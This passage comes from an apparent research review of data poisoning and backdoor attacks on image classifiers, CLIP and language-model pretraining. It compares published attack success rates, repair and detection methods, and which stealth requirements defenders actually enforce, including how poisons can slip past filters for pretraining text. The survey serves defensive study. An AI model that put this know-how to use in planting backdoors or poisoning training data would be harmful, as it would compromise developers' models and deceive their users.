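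Repair lowers accuracy and requires people to check data. A 2-point loss on CIFAR-10 raises the error rate from 4.7% to 6.7%, about 40% more mistakes, and 2.5% of ImageNet is about 31,000 pictures to check. CLIP, a larger model that learns from pictures and captions, was harder to repair with 1% trusted data, and removing a backdoor completely lowered its accuracy by up to 8 points. The detector could still identify the model as backdoored, which would be enough for a developer willing to discard it.

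The evidence for the trade-off is fairly narrow. It covers two datasets and two types of model, both now old, and the ImageNet models started from clean pretrained versions. Each repair result comes from a single run. The detection results depend on one detector, which an attacker could study. The tests did not include subpopulation attacks or attacks without triggers.

### Fewer poisons can be harder to remove

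Lukas and Kerschbaum found that extra poisons made a backdoor harder to remove, so an attacker who used few to avoid detection would be easy to defeat. Min, Qin and colleagues later found the opposite for the simplest kind of repair in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). They retrained CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of backdoor on clean data, either completely or only in the last layer.

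When poisons made up at least 10% of the training set, retraining the last layer alone cut attack success to below 5%. At a poison rate of 1%, BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time after the same retraining, and 99.8% of the time after retraining of the whole model. Min and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's activations. With many poisons, triggered pictures form a group that a new last layer can easily separate from the target class, but with few poisons, they lie among the clean pictures of that class.

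A stronger repair also helped at low poisoning rates. When Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights and retrained the rest, average attack success at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% fell from 90% to 15%, while clean accuracy fell by about 3 points. Their final method pushes the last layer away from its old weights during retraining and needs as few as 50 clean pictures.

Both studies suggest that using more poisoned examples makes a backdoor more visible inside the model. They disagree about whether using fewer makes the backdoor easier to remove, which seems to depend on how the developer tries to remove it. A developer who only fine-tunes on clean data may remove a crudely made backdoor but leave a carefully made one intact.

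*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that attacks with invisible triggers can be more noticeable in a model's activations than BadNets, which uses a visible trigger. It conjectures that a faint trigger changes the pixels less, so the network must respond to it more strongly for the attack to succeed. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) notes that newer attacks try to hide in both the input and the activations. A-Blend and A-Patch attempt this by putting the trigger on some images without changing their labels, to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. On ImageNet, this was not enough to defeat trigger reconstruction.

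### Published attacks under the same conditions

The effect of stealth requirements also depends on ordinary training conditions. An attack may work with a small perturbation budget when the attacker knows the victim's network, but fail when the attacker has to guess it. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks close to their original settings, then tested them and two newer attacks under common rules. Every poisoned image kept its label and differed from the original by at most 8 out of 255 in each pixel value, and all victims used common training methods, including random cropping and flipping.

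| Attack | Original setting | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (*Poison Frogs*) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope (Zhu) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor (Turner and colleagues) | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Not reproduced | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
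| *Witches' Brew* | Not reproduced | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

The figures come from experiments on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 25 of 2,500 training images when the victim retrained only the last layer, and 500 of 50,000 when the victim trained from scratch.

Stealth accounts for only part of the drop. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one condition at a time and found that the smaller budget weakened every attack. Standard training also reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored the target photograph, so an attacker who can't predict exactly how the target will look is unlikely to succeed.

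Some of the original success also came from poisons that broke the requirement the attack was supposed to meet. Feature collision had no fixed limit on pixel changes, and one of its poisons was an unrecognisable picture of a cat. Convex Polytope allowed each pixel value to change by up to 25.5 and produced a very noisy picture of an airplane. An annotator could have rejected either picture.

These results date from 2020. Newer clean-label attacks such as *Checkerboard* have much higher reported success rates with far fewer poisons, though under their own test conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that comparing attacks by poison rate can mislead. When they kept the rate at 1% and varied the training set size, success rates changed without a consistent trend, and the ranking of the attacks could reverse.

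### Attack families against the requirements

The next table combines these results with those for the individual requirements. A hidden-trigger backdoor has a trigger that appears only at test time, as in Sleeper Agent. "Unclear" means that the studies of that family are inconclusive.

| Attack family | Labels look correct | Survives visual inspection | Survives outlier filters | Keeps clean accuracy | Survives inspection of the finished model |
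|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | No | Yes, the picture is genuine | Doubtful, a wrong label raises the loss | Yes, with few flips | Has no trigger to reconstruct |
| Dirty-label backdoor | No | Depends on the trigger | Often not | Yes | Mainly with few poisons |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | Often not | Unclear | Yes | Depends on the attack |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | At small budgets, with less success | Mostly, in the tests so far | Yes | Unclear |
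| Targeted attack with correct labels | Yes | At small budgets, with less success | Unclear | Yes | Has no trigger to reconstruct |
| Subpopulation attack | No | Yes | Often | Mostly | Has no trigger to reconstruct, but tests by group can expose it |
| Availability attack | Varies | Varies | On emails and reviews, but not on digits | No | Rarely gets that far |

No family of attacks meets all of these stealth requirements with a high success rate. Hidden-trigger backdoors and targeted attacks with correct labels come closest, but both still lose much of their success under a perturbation budget of 8/255.

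Subpopulation attacks fail mainly on labels. If nobody checks those, they may be among the hardest attacks to catch.

### Which requirements bind in three settings

The same attack can be hopeless against one dataset and easy against another, depending on which checks the developers run.

| Requirement | Hand-labelled image set | Web image–caption pairs | Language-model pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
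| Labels look correct | Binds strongly | Does not bind | Does not apply, since there are no separate labels |
| Changes are hard to see | Binds to some extent | Does not bind | Has no close equivalent |
| Survives human review | Binds, since people see every example | Does not bind | Hardly binds |
| Survives automatic cleaning | Usually minor | Binds weakly | Binds strongly |
| Keeps clean accuracy | Binds, but backdoors meet it easily | Binds, but backdoors meet it easily | Binds, but no single score covers it |
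| Finished model looks normal | Binds if somebody audits it | Binds if somebody audits it | Hard to enforce by trigger reconstruction |

In a hand-labelled image set, a person looks at every picture. If annotators choose the labels themselves, the attacker can't use label flipping, dirty-label backdoors or the stronger subpopulation attacks, and has to use clean-label methods, which need more poisons. Annotators may still miss faint noise, because their job is to decide what a picture shows, and faint noise doesn't change that. The volunteers in the study by Liu and colleagues were looking for tampering, so they probably noticed more than paid annotators would.

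This protection is expensive. According to *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, labelling ImageNet cost an estimated several million dollars, which is one reason developers train on captions from the web instead. The paper's experiments poisoned a collection of 3 million captioned pictures with wrong captions and a visible patch. With 300 poisons, or 0.01% of the collection, the backdoor succeeded about half the time. A targeted attack with three poisons made the model give one picture the attacker's label 40% of the time. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

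Developers designed the collection's automatic cleaning to remove label noise and exact duplicates, so slightly different copies got through. But the attacker had to vary the captions. A model of this kind has one network for pictures and one for text. If every poison has the same caption, training can fit the poisons by changing only the text network. Varied captions make it easier for training to change the picture network.

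The backdoor left a strong trace in the finished model. Two unrelated pictures typically had a similarity of about 0.1, but adding the trigger to both raised it to 0.78. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could search for a pattern that makes the model rate all pictures as similar. This fits Lukas and Kerschbaum's finding that backdoors in CLIP were hard to remove but easy to detect. For web image–caption pairs, the check most likely to stop the attacker may therefore come after training.

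In language-model pretraining, the filters matter most, because random human review is unlikely to find a few hundred poisons. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, the filters removed most pages with planted comments, but they scored each page as a whole. Gibberish that no annotator would accept can therefore work as a poison if its page passes the filters.

Trigger reconstruction is also harder to apply to language models. Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, and each search took 14.6 seconds for the face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and the behaviour the attacker planted may take many tokens to appear. At the same speed, one search for each of 50,000 tokens would take more than eight days, and each search would be much slower on a large model. The method also adjusts pixel colours gradually, which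 has no direct equivalent for words.

### Requirements that nobody checks

If web datasets go into training without human review, much of the work on invisible triggers and correct labels aims to pass a check that nobody performs. Schwarzschild and colleagues partly concede this, writing that avoiding automated detection may matter more in many contexts than resembling the original image. Their benchmark still limits visible changes because most attack papers claim that resemblance. Stealth claims are often loosely supported as well. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* observes that earlier work on backdoor attacks supports these claims with ad hoc measures or tests against particular defences.

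A threat model with unneeded requirements can make a system look safer than it is. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* estimates that, at the poison rates earlier clean-label attacks needed, an attacker would have to alter a million pictures in CLIP's training set, which it calls unrealistic. An attacker who can write false captions needs 100 to 10,000 times fewer poisons, so someone who had read only about the clean-label attacks could wrongly conclude that web-scale training was safe.

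The attacker usually has to act first, and defenders may start checking later. Poisoned pictures can stay in a dataset for years, and a developer can run a new filter on old data at any time. The detector by Lukas and Kerschbaum doesn't need the training data, so an auditor could apply it to a model trained long ago. Companies also have a motive to check. Data poisoning was the most feared attack on machine learning in a survey of 28 organisations that Schwarzschild and colleagues cite, although worried companies don't necessarily inspect their data.

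When several stealth requirements apply at once, how much each one matters depends on how practical the corresponding check is for the defender. Removing exact duplicates is easy, and developers already do it for other reasons. Auditing a trained image classifier takes a few hours of computing and some trusted images. Rejecting every mismatched caption would discard many that aren't poisoned, and reading a useful share of a pretraining collection would take years. An attacker can reasonably ignore the last two checks for now, but it would be risky to assume that nobody will run the first two.

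If the developers of an image–caption model could filter out most false captions, they would push attackers back towards clean-label methods, which need far more poisoned examples. The estimate of a million pictures is probably too high today, because attacks such as *Checkerboard* need much lower poisoning rates, and Souly and colleagues' results on language models suggest that the number needed may not grow with the dataset.
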